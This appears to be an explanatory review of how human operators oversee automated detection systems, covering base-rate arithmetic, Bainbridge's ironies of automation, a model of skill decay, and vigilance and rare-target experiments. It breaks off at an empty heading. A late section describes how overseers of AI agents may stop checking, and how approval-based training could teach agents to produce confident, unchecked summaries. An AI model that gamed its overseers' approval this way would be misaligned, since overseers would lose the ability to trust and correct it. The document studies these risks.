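# Human operators' skill and the oversight of automated detection systems

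## What automated detection leaves for people to do

Automated detection systems sort cases or events into "suspect" and "not suspect". During a colonoscopy, software can draw a box on the live video around a possible polyp, a growth in the lining of the bowel. Other programs highlight possible tumours on X-ray images, find signs of a break-in in a computer network's records, or warn control room staff that a plant is drifting out of its normal range. In most of these settings, a person is still responsible for the result. Human oversight is that person's work of checking the machine and stepping in when it goes wrong.

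Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgment, a set criterion or the law calls for it. They measure its effectiveness by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which is a demanding standard. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act provides for human overseers of high-risk systems, but the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warned that adding a human to a decision process does not by itself improve the outcomes. Whether it does depends largely on which tasks remain for the person, and on whether the person can still do them after years of working with a system that is usually right.

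### The vocabulary of detection

A detector is any automated system that sorts cases, whether it follows fixed rules (raise an alarm after ten wrong passwords in a row) or uses machine learning, which derives its rules from past examples. The operator is the person who works with the detector and is responsible for the result. If the detector draws a box around a real polyp, that is a hit. If it draws no box when a real polyp is on the screen, that is a miss, and a box around an air bubble is a false alarm. The same terms apply to people, so a radiologist who sends home a woman with cancer has missed a case.

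The hit rate is the share of real cases that the detector, or the person, finds. Medical papers call it sensitivity. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags, so a rate of 4% means that it flags 4 of every 100 healthy patients. The share of alarms that are false is a different figure, which also depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that are real. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) gives the example of a test that is right 99% of the time, for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because there are so many healthy people that the 1% of them who test positive far outnumber the sick people who do.

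The threshold is the level of evidence at which a detector or a person flags a case as suspect. A smoke alarm with a low threshold catches more fires but also goes off more often for burnt toast. The hit rate and false-alarm rate are both 100% for a detector that flags everything and 0% for one that flags nothing.

Psychologists use d-prime, written d′, to separate this choice of threshold from real ability. It measures how far apart real and harmless cases lie in the available evidence, in units of the spread within each group. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, d′ equals z(hit rate) minus z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. Suppose one radiologist calls back 90% of the women with cancer and 10% of the healthy ones for further tests, while a colleague calls back 80% and 4%. Both have a d′ of about 2.6, so they tell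 cancer from healthy tissue about equally well, but the colleague wants more evidence before calling a woman back. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2025) applies this way of thinking to the overseer, who must detect the machine's errors.

### Five tasks

In *Ironies of Automation*, an essay on industrial control, Bainbridge (1983) observed that automation leaves operators to monitor the system and take over when it fails. For automated detectors, it helps to divide the remaining work further, into five tasks.

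Judging alarms is the most visible task left to people. An endoscopist looks at the box on the screen and decides whether it holds a polyp or a bubble. In a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's networks, analysts begin with triage, sorting alarms into those to dismiss and those to investigate. The detector has already shown where to look, so the operator must be skilled at telling real cases from lookalikes, and gets plenty of practice at it.

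To find what the system missed, people have to look where no alarm has sounded. Nothing shows them where to look, real cases are rare, and feedback comes late, if at all. A radiologist may learn of an overlooked tumour only when the patient falls ill.

People also have to find out why a detector is wrong, which requires knowledge of the detector as well as of the bowels or networks it examines. A security analyst facing a burst of false alarms has to work out whether the company installed new software overnight, somebody wrote a rule too broadly, or an attacker is deliberately triggering alarms to hide an attack.

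Correcting the detector can mean overriding a single output, tuning the threshold or the rules, or reporting the fault to someone who can retrain the system. One person can rarely do all three. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting the report on one patient, from systemic oversight, in which developers watch performance over many cases and redesign or retrain the system. They add compliance oversight, such as a hospital's compliance officer using patient reports to order retraining. In their account, intervening requires both the understanding to see that something is wrong and the control to change it. Someone who is responsible for oversight but lacks that control provides only the illusion of it. An operator who can override but cannot tune has to rely on the reporting channel, and will see the same error again if nobody reads the reports.

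Last, the operator may have to do the detection alone, because the software has crashed or its makers did not plan for the case. This requires the whole skill, including the search that the machine normally performs.

### Ten thousand cases

This example shows how unevenly a detector divides the work. Of 10,000 cases, 50 are real, a base rate of 0.5%. The detector has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 4%.

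| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Harmless | 398 | 9,552 | 9,950 |
| Total | 443 | 9,557 | 10,000 |

An operator who judges alarms will dismiss about nine for every real one, which is tedious, but real cases keep turning up. Of the 9,557 cases without an alarm, five are real, or about 1 in 1,900. Searching for those is a different job because most of the search will find nothing, whether it lasts a day or a month.

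Operators also cannot tell a good detector from a poor one by noticing that nothing bad happened when it raised no alarm. If the detector were much worse and caught only half of the real cases, it would leave 25 of them among 9,577 unflagged cases, and the absence of an alarm would still be correct 99.7% of the time. Axelsson derives the general result that when real cases are rare enough, the absence of an alarm is almost always correct whatever the hit rate, because nearly all cases are harmless.

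If the detector's hit rate rises to 98% and its false-alarm rate stays the same, one real case remains among 9,553 unflagged items. This is clearly better for the patients or the network, but it makes real cases nearly five times as rare among the unflagged items and gives the searcher less practice at finding them. Bainbridge's argument that better automation can weaken the people who oversee it starts from this loss of practice.

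The number of false alarms depends on how the hit rate was raised to 98%. The detector in the example has a d′ of about 3.0. A detector that reaches 98% through a higher d′, about 3.8, still produces 398 false alarms. If the owner only lowers the old detector's threshold, the bell-curve formula gives a false-alarm rate of roughly 16%, or about 1,630 false alarms, so only one alarm in 34 would be real.

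Detecting intrusions on a computer network can be much harder than this. Axelsson imagined a small installation that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. With a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, 58% of the alarms would be real. With a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real even if the hit rate were perfect, and he thought nobody would then bother to react. His traffic figures are assumptions from 1999, but the same arithmetic applies to any detector of rare events in a large stream of data.

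### Two arrangements

How much a human operator adds depends on their place in the detection process. For example, the original detector might be paired with an operator who recognises 80% of real cases.

If the operator sees only the alarms, the detector passes on 45 real cases and the operator recognises 36 of them. That is fewer than the detector flagged, and fewer than the 40 the operator would have found by examining all 10,000 cases unaided. The arrangement saves labour, since the operator examines only 443 cases, and it removes most of the false alarms. However, the operator cannot recover the real cases the detector missed, because they never reach the operator.

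Alternatively, the operator searches everything, and a case counts as found if either the operator or the detector detects it. If their errors are independent, both miss a given case with a probability of 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%, so together they find 49 of the 50.

The phrase "either the operator or the detector" means that the operator may not veto an alarm. If the operator has the final word on every case, with the same 20% chance of error whether or not there is an alarm, the pair finds 36 of the flagged cases and 4 of the unflagged ones, for a total of 40. The operator would find the same number alone. The detector then helps only to the extent that its mark makes a real case easier to recognise.

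*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) examines this problem in breast screening, where software marks X-ray images and a reader decides whether to recall the woman. It divides the reader's job into noticing a suspicious feature and classifying it. The software gives the reader a second chance to notice the feature, but the reader alone classifies it, so a tumour that the software has marked can still be missed if the reader judges it harmless.

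The chance that both the detector and the operator miss a case equals the product of their miss rates plus a covariance term, which is positive when the cases that are hard for the detector are also hard for the operator. Suppose 10 of the 50 real cases are faint and 40 are plain. The detector misses 4 faint cases and 1 plain one, and the operator misses 6 faint cases and 4 plain ones. Their overall hit rates are still 90% and 80%. If their errors are independent within each group, they jointly miss 2.5 cases on average, compared with 1 if their errors were fully independent. In the worst case, the operator misses every case that the detector misses, so the pair finds 45 and the operator's full search of the 9,557 unflagged cases finds no more. A detector with a lower hit rate could therefore help the operator more if it missed different cases from the ones the operator misses.

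Strigini and colleagues used invented figures, which they judged realistic, to show the limits of improving the machine. In their example, the reader and machine together missed 18.9% of cancers. Cutting the machine's misses on easy cases to a tenth lowered this to 18.7%, because the reader caught most of those cases anyway. The same improvement on difficult cases lowered it to 17.1%. On these figures, a machine that never missed would still leave 16.6%. These are the cancers that the reader fails to recall even when the machine marks them correctly, so only a change in the reader could reduce them.

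A workplace also has to protect readers' independence. Readers can examine the images before looking at the marks, or look at both together, which is faster but lets the marks influence their judgment. Strigini and colleagues preferred having readers examine the images first in principle, but doubted that they would keep to this order unless the set-up enforced it.

### Three ways in which oversight fails

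When both the detector and the operator miss a real case, the record usually shows only that they missed it, although the miss could have happened in quite different ways.

The operator may have had the evidence in view but followed the machine against it. This is automation bias, which includes both acting on a false alarm and treating the absence of an alarm as proof that nothing is there. Or the operator may have been inattentive and never looked at the evidence. That can come from complacency, which means checking a usually reliable machine less often than its real error rate warrants, or from the vigilance decrement, the decline in detection as a person keeps watching for rare signals. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that complacency arises when other tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention.

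The remaining possibility is that the operator looked and made an independent judgment, but no longer had the skill to get it right. This loss of skill, called deskilling, happens when a machine takes over the work that kept the operator in practice. Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, reviewed 52 papers from the journal *Human Factors* and treated skill decay separately from complacency. They describe a vicious circle in which people who can no longer take over depend even more on the machine. Telling such an operator to pay closer attention will not help, and neither will giving extra training to someone who has no time to look.

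A miss does not always fit a single category of error. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) object to the habit of blaming complacency, partly because the word puts the fault on the operator. Dismissing false alarms takes time, so a reader may cut the search short even without trusting the software. Readers also know that a screening programme can handle only a limited number of recalls. If a sensitive tool adds to that number, they may reasonably require more evidence before recalling a woman whose image the tool has not marked, and so miss a borderline cancer they would have caught unaided. In Alberdi and colleagues' own mammography study, decisions could be biased even when readers openly mistrusted the software.

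A reader's hit rate can drop by the same amount whether the reader has lost skill or only raised the threshold, but d′ distinguishes the two. Lost skill lowers d′, while a higher threshold reduces both hits and false alarms and leaves d′ unchanged. A study that reports only hits therefore cannot be used to tell which has happened.

To tell whether an operator deferred to the machine or wasn't paying attention, researchers need to control the machine's errors and record where the operator looked. Laboratory and simulator studies can do both. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues gave people a run of correct advice and then either wrong advice or none, to see how they responded to the first failure. Such sessions are generally too short to show skill declining. To measure that, researchers have to compare people's unaided detection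 before and after a long period of working with the detector, as clinical studies of colonoscopy have done. Fieldwork and interviews can show why operators stop checking, but seldom how many real cases they missed. An accident report can trace a single failure in detail without showing how often such failures happen.

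## The theoretical argument that better detection can weaken its overseers

The idea that a better machine can leave its overseers less able to correct it comes from process plants and cockpits, which were automated decades before polyp-detection software existed. Bainbridge reasoned from what psychologists knew about memory, attention and practice, not from an experiment of her own, to work out what would happen to people who spend years watching an automated process.

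### From leftover tasks to lost practice

Her argument begins with the designer, who considers operators unreliable and inefficient and so automates as much of their work as possible. The operator keeps whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. Nobody planned these remaining tasks as a job, and they include coping with the designer's mistakes.

Taking over from a failed machine is the hardest task left to the operator. An experienced plant operator can bring a process to a new level in a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Physical skills like this fade without use, so an expert who has spent years only watching may perform like a beginner when taking over. Operators usually take over when something has gone wrong with the process, which requires more skill than normal running.

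Radiologists depend little on manual control skills, so Bainbridge's separate argument about knowledge applies to them better. She argued that people recall knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and that they build it up only by acting on it and learning whether they were right. Classroom teaching without practice is a poor replacement. A detector reduces this practice because an endoscopist gets fewer chances to find a polyp before the software marks it.

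She distinguished this stored knowledge from the operator's picture of what the process is doing at the moment. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone called in without that time lacks this picture, however skilled they are, so poor performance in the first minutes after a failure does not prove that they have lost their skill.

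Even highly motivated people cannot effectively monitor a display where little happens for more than about half an hour, so they need an alarm, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge also pointed out that if a company installs a computer because human judgment was not good enough, it is odd to use human judgment to check the computer. She called the human monitor's task impossible, which is too strong for detection, since even an operator who is less accurate than the detector can catch some of its misses.

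She reported a concern that the people then watching automated plants, who had once run them by hand, were "riding on their skills", and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. She offered no measurements. But if the concern is sound, the first years with a new detector are a poor guide to later ones, because the staff in those years learned to find cases before it was introduced.

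The other remark is that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because they rarely need anyone to step in. Operators who deal with alarms all day, by contrast, stay in practice through their ordinary work.

### What later accidents confirm

In *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, Strauch (2017), a former employee of the US National Transportation Safety Board, compared the essay's predictions with three decades of accidents and found several that matched closely. On a cruise ship, an officer who did not understand why the automatic navigation system was turning so sharply switched to manual steering. His corrections made the swings worse, and 298 people were injured. Bainbridge had warned that an operator taking over might make a process oscillate in this way.

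A 2010 pipeline rupture near Marshall, Michigan, is more directly about detection. Alarms went off in the control centre almost at once, but for more than 17 hours the operators attributed them to a gap in the flow of oil, and they restarted the pumps twice. They called in supervisors, who made the same wrong diagnosis. Bainbridge had foreseen this too, writing that a supervisor who has not kept up the relevant knowledge cannot take over either.

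Strauch also describes three airliner accidents, in 1984, 2009 and 2013, in which crews left the airspeed to the automatic throttle and failed to monitor it. The airline in the 2013 accident had discouraged its pilots from flying by hand.

These cases support what Bainbridge wrote about monitoring and diagnosis. They are weaker evidence that skill decays, because Strauch gives no measurements of the same people before and after years of automation. In one case, the pilot's lack of skill preceded his reliance on the autopilot. The captain of a turboprop that crashed near Columbus, Ohio, in 1994 had failed two flight examinations, partly because of trouble with instrument approaches, and afterwards he usually let the autopilot fly them. A good detector could similarly hide a reader's lack of skill.

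Accidents also became rarer while automation spread. When Bainbridge published her essay, two or three major air transport accidents a year were not uncommon in the United States. When Strauch wrote, the most recent fatal airline jet accident there had happened in 2013. He thought this was probably a real improvement, due to better equipment, procedures, oversight and training, but allowed that it might be chance. Automation may therefore weaken operators and still make the whole system safer.

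It is also unclear how far findings from plants and cockpits apply elsewhere. Vu and colleagues raise this doubt about office work because the research mostly concerns physical control tasks, often in emergencies. A theory of detection needs a measure of what the person and the machine each contribute to finding a case.

### Two detectors looking at one case

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, treated the person as a second detector. In this approach, as Gan and Gan (2026) describe it in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, a human and an automated monitor each observe a channel of evidence about the same case, and the two channels are partly correlated. For example, if a radiologist and a program read the same blurred image, the blur will impair both readings.

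Suppose the person has a d′ of 1.5 and the machine a d′ of 2.5. If their evidence is independent, the squares add up, so the best possible combination has a d′ of √(1.5² + 2.5²), or about 2.9. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the machine alone finds 80% of real cases and the pair finds 90%. If the random errors in the two channels have a correlation ρ, the standard formula becomes:

d′² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂) / (1 − ρ²)

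With ρ at 0.5, the pair's d′ falls to about 2.52 and its hit rate to 81%, so the person adds almost nothing.

Gan and Gan point out that this kind of analysis takes the person's ability as given. They ask instead how that ability changes when the people in charge decide, year after year, how much of it is worth paying for.

### Why a better detector lowers the value of skill

Li Gan is an economist at Texas A&M University, and Eric Gan works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They model an organisation whose detector, which they call a checker, sometimes stops working. In each period the organisation decides how much routine work to leave to people as practice and how much training to buy. Practice, training and missed cases all cost money. Skill fades unless practice or training restores it.

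The calculation treats the evidence from people and machine as independent, so the squares of their d′ values add up. The total is a baseline of 0.25 for people without special training, plus an amount for acquired skill and the square of the detector's d′. The false-alarm rate stays at 5%.

The effect comes from diminishing returns. Suppose training raises a team's acquired skill from 1 to 2 on this scale. With no detector, the team's hit rate rises from 30% to 44%. With a detector whose d′ is 1.5, the joint hit rate rises from 59% to 68%, and with one whose d′ is 4, it rises from 99.4% to 99.6%. With the better detector, the training prevents hardly any misses on an ordinary day, although it would be as useful as ever in an outage. An organisation that weighs the cost of training against expected misses therefore buys less of it.

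Gan and Gan ran the model for three detectors, each of which works for a long time and then fails.

| Detector's own d′ | Routine work kept for practice | Hit rate while it works | Hit rate when it first fails | One period later | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 75.6% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| 2.5 | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 56.7% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
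| 4.0 | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 36.2% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

In the model, the organisation with the best detector goes from finding nearly everything to finding about a fifth. This happens even though nobody is lazy or deceived. The managers foresee the loss of skill and bear the full consequences of every miss, but they still let practice lapse.

Over a long run that includes periods when the detector works and periods when it fails, the organisation with the best detector misses 8.8% of real cases, compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the weakest. During outages alone, the organisation with the best detector misses more, at 41.3% compared with 23.0%.

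In the model, keeping a reserve of skill raises costs only modestly. If the organisation with the best detector had to be able to find at least half of real cases during any outage, its costs would rise by about 15%, from 0.70 to 0.81 in the model's units. That is still much less than the 1.20 for an organisation with the middle detector, which meets the standard without being required to. However, an organisation can perform worse in an outage if it bears only part of the harm from its misses. With the middle detector, an organisation that bears only 30% of that harm finds 23% of real cases when the detector first fails, compared with 50% for one that bears all of it.

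### What the result depends on

All these hit rates come from a simulation. Gan and Gan chose its parameters for illustration and did not estimate them from any hospital or security team. Skill fades by 15% per period, and a period has no fixed length. The detector is down a fifth of the time, in long outages, which would be very poor reliability for hospital software. Rarer outages would give the organisation even less reason to keep people in practice, but it would also need their weakened skills less often.

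The 21.5% figure is the worst case, reached after a long spell without trouble. People working without the best detector find about 28% in the first period, averaged over all the simulated outages.

Some of the model's assumptions are more optimistic than real life. It assumes that everyone knows immediately when the detector has failed, and that they use its evidence perfectly while it works, which rules out automation bias. It also assumes that real cases arrive at the same rate whether or not the detector works, but an attacker who could choose the moment would strike just after the failure, when people miss 78.5% of cases.

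The result itself depends on two other assumptions. First, people must add information while the detector is working. If they mattered only during outages, a better detector would not by itself make their skill less valuable. Second, person and machine must be substitutes. Some tools instead make expert interpretation more useful. For example, a more detailed scan might reveal more to those who can read it, so a better tool could justify more training.

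The effect also depends on the false-alarm rate. Above about 2.3%, a better detector always substitutes for skill. Below that, when detection is poor, extra evidence can have increasing returns, so a better detector may raise the value of skill. Gan and Gan prove that the detector still reduces investment in skill if it can find at least half of real cases using only the baseline evidence. Security teams work far below 2.3% because they cannot investigate one in fifty harmless log records, so for them the result depends on having a fairly good detector.

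A better detector need not weaken the people who oversee it if training exercises can easily replace the practice they lose, or if their skill hardly fades without practice. The rate of decay is an input to the model, so the model's results can't be evidence that skill fades. That evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as tests of airline pilots' manual and mental skills.

### Buying back hits with false alarms

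An organisation with weak operators can still raise their hit rate immediately by telling them to flag more cases. In the worst case above, people find 21.5% of real cases at a 5% false-alarm rate. Their d′ is z(21.5%) − z(5%), or −0.79 + 1.65, about 0.86. If they accept a false-alarm rate of 20%, the same d′ gives a hit rate of about 50.6%.

In the earlier example of 10,000 cases, 50 of them real, these people would find about 25 real cases instead of 11, but false alarms would rise from about 500 to 2,000, or roughly 100 more for each additional real case found. A hospital might accept this for a week if the follow-up is a second look at an image, but not if it is a biopsy.

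The lower threshold also reduces the skill an organisation needs to keep in reserve. To find 90% of real cases without the detector, operators in the model need an acquired skill of 8.31 at a 5% false-alarm rate, but only 4.26 at a 20% rate. At the extreme, operators would hold back every case until the detector is available again, which would prevent any misses but stop all work in the meantime.

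### Why retraining starts too late

Training that begins on the day the detector fails cannot help with that day's cases, and skill may keep fading until the training takes effect. Suppose a team must find at least half of real cases without its detector, at a 5% false-alarm rate. It loses 10% of its acquired skill each period, and new training first helps four periods after the failure, so the team must rely on its existing skill for the current period and the next three. If its hit rate starts at exactly 50%, the rate will fall to about 41% by the last of those periods.

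It must start with 1.37 times the required skill, or a hit rate of about 60%, to stay above half throughout. Gan and Gan's general rule is that the starting skill must be the required skill divided by q to the power L − 1, where q is the share of skill that survives each period and L is the number of periods before training takes effect. The reserve grows quickly with the delay, so a skill that takes years to learn needs a much larger reserve than one that takes a week.

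The rule assumes that no help arrives in the meantime. The reserve needed is smaller if some trainees are already close to qualifying, or if working unaided during the outage is enough by itself to maintain people's skills. The recoveries in the table are quick because training there takes effect in the next period. If it took longer, the organisation with the best detector would stay near its low point for longer.

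The frequency of outages is also an incomplete guide to readiness, because their length matters too. A detector might be down for a fifth of the time in scattered short breaks, or it might run for years and then be unavailable for months. Slow retraining is useful only in the second case, because short breaks end before it can take effect.

### When a lost skill does not matter

People have abandoned many skills without regret. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, gives an example from Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System, a US hospital group. Chehade once worried that young surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, they no longer need to, because they can treat many of those complications without open surgery.

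This was a remark at a conference, and Tanner gives no figures for the patients whose complications arose in the meantime. The reasoning is still sound, and theorists of lost skill accept a version of it. Bainbridge thought that where shutting a plant down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically so that the operator doesn't have to take over. She also wanted a reliable automatic response to failures that unfold within seconds, since no person could react in time. Gan and Gan likewise say that the human reserve can be small or zero if a second detector is available, the decision can safely wait, or outside experts can arrive in time.

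For detection, this works only if people can tell that the tool has failed. They will notice a crash, but they can miss a fall in the hit rate, as in the example of 10,000 cases. To catch it, somebody would have to test the detector regularly on new cases with known answers. Some of those answers come from experts who can find the cases without the tool, so a profession that has lost the skill entirely may struggle to check its tools.

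The substitute would also have to succeed where the first tool fails. A second program trained on the same images may miss the same tumours. If a clinic can rebook a colonoscopy, delay is a good substitute. A security team cannot postpone an attack, though it may be able to disconnect the affected machines.

Chehade's example also differs from detection because open surgery had become a fallback, used only when the newer method ran into trouble. An endoscopist needs a trained eye even while the software is working, so losing that skill makes routine examinations worse too.

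Letting operators' skills decline is easiest to justify when they would use those skills only during an obvious outage and the work can wait. It is hardest to justify when the skills are needed to catch the detector's misses, because no one finds out that the skill was needed.

### The extension to AI agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing and running code, with little human direction. Their thesis is that "oversight degrades the overseer". The person overseeing an agent has to notice a bad step among many plausible ones and refuse to approve it. No alarm signals the bad step, and the overseer is often the same person who wants the task finished.

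It is a position paper with no new experiment, and most of its evidence for declining ability comes from people who were not overseeing agents. It cites 1990s research on automation, the colonoscopy study in which unaided detection fell after AI was introduced, a review of students who rely on chatbots, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model.

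The evidence about agents themselves comes mainly from personal accounts and studies of software developers. Experienced developers trusted that an agent would do what its plan said, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Others complained online that approving one step after another was tedious. These reports make it plausible that developers become inattentive and take risky shortcuts, but they do not show that developers have become worse at finding errors.

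Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while it works. The tasks do differ in this way, but the difference does not establish how quickly skill fades.

Mitchell and colleagues' main addition to the older theory is a feedback loop. In the plants Bainbridge described, the machine did not change as the operator declined. Developers of AI systems, however, often use people's approval as a training signal, so a tired overseer who approves a confident summary without checking it may train the agent to produce more of them. The overseer and the agent would then get worse together. Mitchell and colleagues describe the loop as potential, and support it with findings that users prefer chatbots that agree with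 them and rate some conversations favourably even when these leave them with less accurate beliefs.

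## Laboratory experiments on watching for misses and judging alarms

Bainbridge's half-hour limit on watching a quiet display goes back to wartime work on radar. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that British operators were missing German submarines on their airborne radar screens, and that in 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth accepted a commission to find out why. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review written with tank crews in mind, the operators missed more signals the longer they had been on watch, even though they were well trained and had every reason to try hard. In the laboratory, Mackworth knew when every signal appeared, so he could count the misses, which nobody could do on patrol.

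### An hour with the clock

In Mackworth's clock test, published in 1948, a six-inch pointer moved around a blank white surface in equal steps, one per second. Occasionally it skipped a step, and the watcher had to report each skip. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes, or one movement in 100. Some people watched for an hour, others for two hours, and a third group for two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break between them.

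According to the National Academies, detection fell by about 10% after the first half-hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two hours. It recovered fully after a break. Later experiments with other tasks found that the decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and that at least half of it happens in the first 15.

Mackworth also tried to keep people alert. In one version, they watched the clock while waiting for a telephone message. Waiting made their detection worse overall, but it improved sharply when a call came after an hour urging them to try harder. In another version, a second display showed an aircraft that would supposedly enter a danger zone after an hour, and Mackworth told the watchers to expect more signals then. This had no effect. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, count the call as an interruption, like a rest break, and conclude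 that urging people to be attentive does nothing by itself. If they are right, a supervisor would do better to give a tired operator something else to do than to explain why the task matters.

### What fades during a watch

Psychologists have argued since 1963 about whether the hit rate falls because d′ falls or because the threshold becomes stricter. That year, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that d′ held steady and the threshold rose, while J. Mackworth and Taylor found that d′ fell when people watched for brief pauses in a moving clock hand.

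Klein and Feltmate trace later attempts to reconcile these results. Raja Parasuraman had people listen to sounds for 45 minutes, at either 15 or 30 a minute. Some had to detect a tone hidden in a burst of noise. Others had to notice when a tone was slightly louder than usual, which meant remembering the usual loudness. Hits and false alarms both fell in all four groups, as they do when a threshold rises. d′ fell only in the group that had to remember the usual loudness at the faster pace. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues found some loss of d′ in the great majority of 138 experimental conditions, so the loss may be more common than Parasuraman's experiment suggests.

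Part of the trouble is that people in these experiments raise so few false alarms. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, point out that if false alarms start near zero, a stricter threshold can't visibly reduce them. Suppose a watcher sees 2,000 harmless events in half an hour and raises one false alarm. If the hit rate then drops from 80% to 65% purely because the threshold has risen, the expected number of false alarms falls from 1 to about 0.2, a change too small to detect in a single session.

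A watcher may also have stopped looking. Suppose someone who finds 80% of signals, with a 5% false-alarm rate, spends a fifth of the time looking out of the window. The hit rate drops to 64% and the false-alarm rate to 4%. The bell-curve formula then gives a lower d′, 2.1 instead of 2.5, and a stricter threshold, although the person's eyesight and judgment haven't changed. Klein and Feltmate think lapses like this may account for some of the reported losses of d′.

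Practice can protect against the decline in performance during a watch. The National Academies describe an experiment by Fisk and Schneider in which people practised a detection task over several hundred trials until recognition became automatic. Their performance stayed stable throughout the watch, while performance on tasks that still took deliberate effort declined. This matters for Bainbridge's argument about lost practice, because an operator who no longer recognises a polyp or an intrusion at a glance may tire sooner, as well as being less accurate when fresh.

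### When targets are rare

Unlike the signals on Mackworth's clock, a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. A radiologist can look again, so a moment's inattention need not cause a miss. Readers still miss rare targets more often than common ones. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of baggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did.

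Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the experiment but let half the participants correct their answers. Twenty young adults each searched 1,400 pictures of scattered objects for a tool, at their own pace, and answered by pressing one of two keys. The ten who could not change an answer missed 10% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 19% when a tenth did and 31% when only 2% did. Their false-alarm rate fell as tools became rarer, from 0.70% to 0.22% and then to 0.06%. The bell-curve formula gives a d′ of about 3.7 in all three cases, which is what a pure change of threshold would produce, though the calculation rests on fewer than 20 false alarms among the ten people.

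The other ten could press a third key to reverse their previous answer. They missed 27% of the rarest tools before these corrections and 10% after. They had noticed many of the tools just after they had pressed "absent" out of habit. So the constant d′ correctly describes the pattern of their answers but doesn't explain how they came to give them.

Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rarity might not be a general cause of misses, and doubted that hasty key presses explain errors in radiology, where readers typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. Letting people correct themselves did not solve the problem in later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage. People still missed more of the rare targets, so something other than haste must have caused those misses. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, describes the usual explanation, that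 people demand more evidence and stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most of the misses to wandering attention, after an experiment in which 60 people searched for targets present in either 10% or 50% of images.

### Tired or merely used to finding nothing

Fatigue and rarity both lower the hit rate, and an operator on a long, quiet shift faces both. They call for different remedies, because rest relieves fatigue but doesn't make targets less rare. Fleck and Mitroff offered a break after every 200 pictures and encouraged people to take it, but misses still tripled.

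In an experiment from the 1960s, which Klein and Feltmate describe, people saw a row of six discs every two seconds and had to say whether one was slightly larger. The share of rows with a larger disc ranged from 2% to 36%. When larger discs were more common, people reported them more readily, with more hits and more false alarms. As time passed, hits and false alarms both tended to fall, but people's ability to tell the two kinds of row apart (d′) did not change.

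The two effects may also have a common cause. The National Academies suggest that people come to a watch expecting more signals than they will get, and raise their threshold as they learn the true rate, so some of what looks like tiredness would be learning. People who first practised with frequent signals also did better later, even when signals had become rare. This is a concern for anyone who learns to search on cases that a detector has already cleared, because signals are rare among them.

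Misses have proved hard to reduce, although it should be possible to shift the threshold back if a shifted threshold causes them. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven attempts, which included making people slow down and having two people search together. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of images with frequent targets and telling people whether they were right. It also increased false alarms, which is the usual trade-off for more hits. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) likewise describes the effect as stubborn and examines planted test items as a remedy.

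In the earlier example of 10,000 cases, about one alarm in ten was real, which is well within the range these experiments cover, but only one in 1,900 of the cases without an alarm (0.05%) was a miss. The nearest evidence on targets this rare comes from a smartphone game in which players search luggage for 78 kinds of forbidden item. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, analysed millions of trials of the game. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. This may be partly because players who have hardly ever seen an item don't know what it looks like. An operator searching for a detector's misses could have the same problem if the detector tends to miss unusual cases.

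### Instruction, experience and wrong advice

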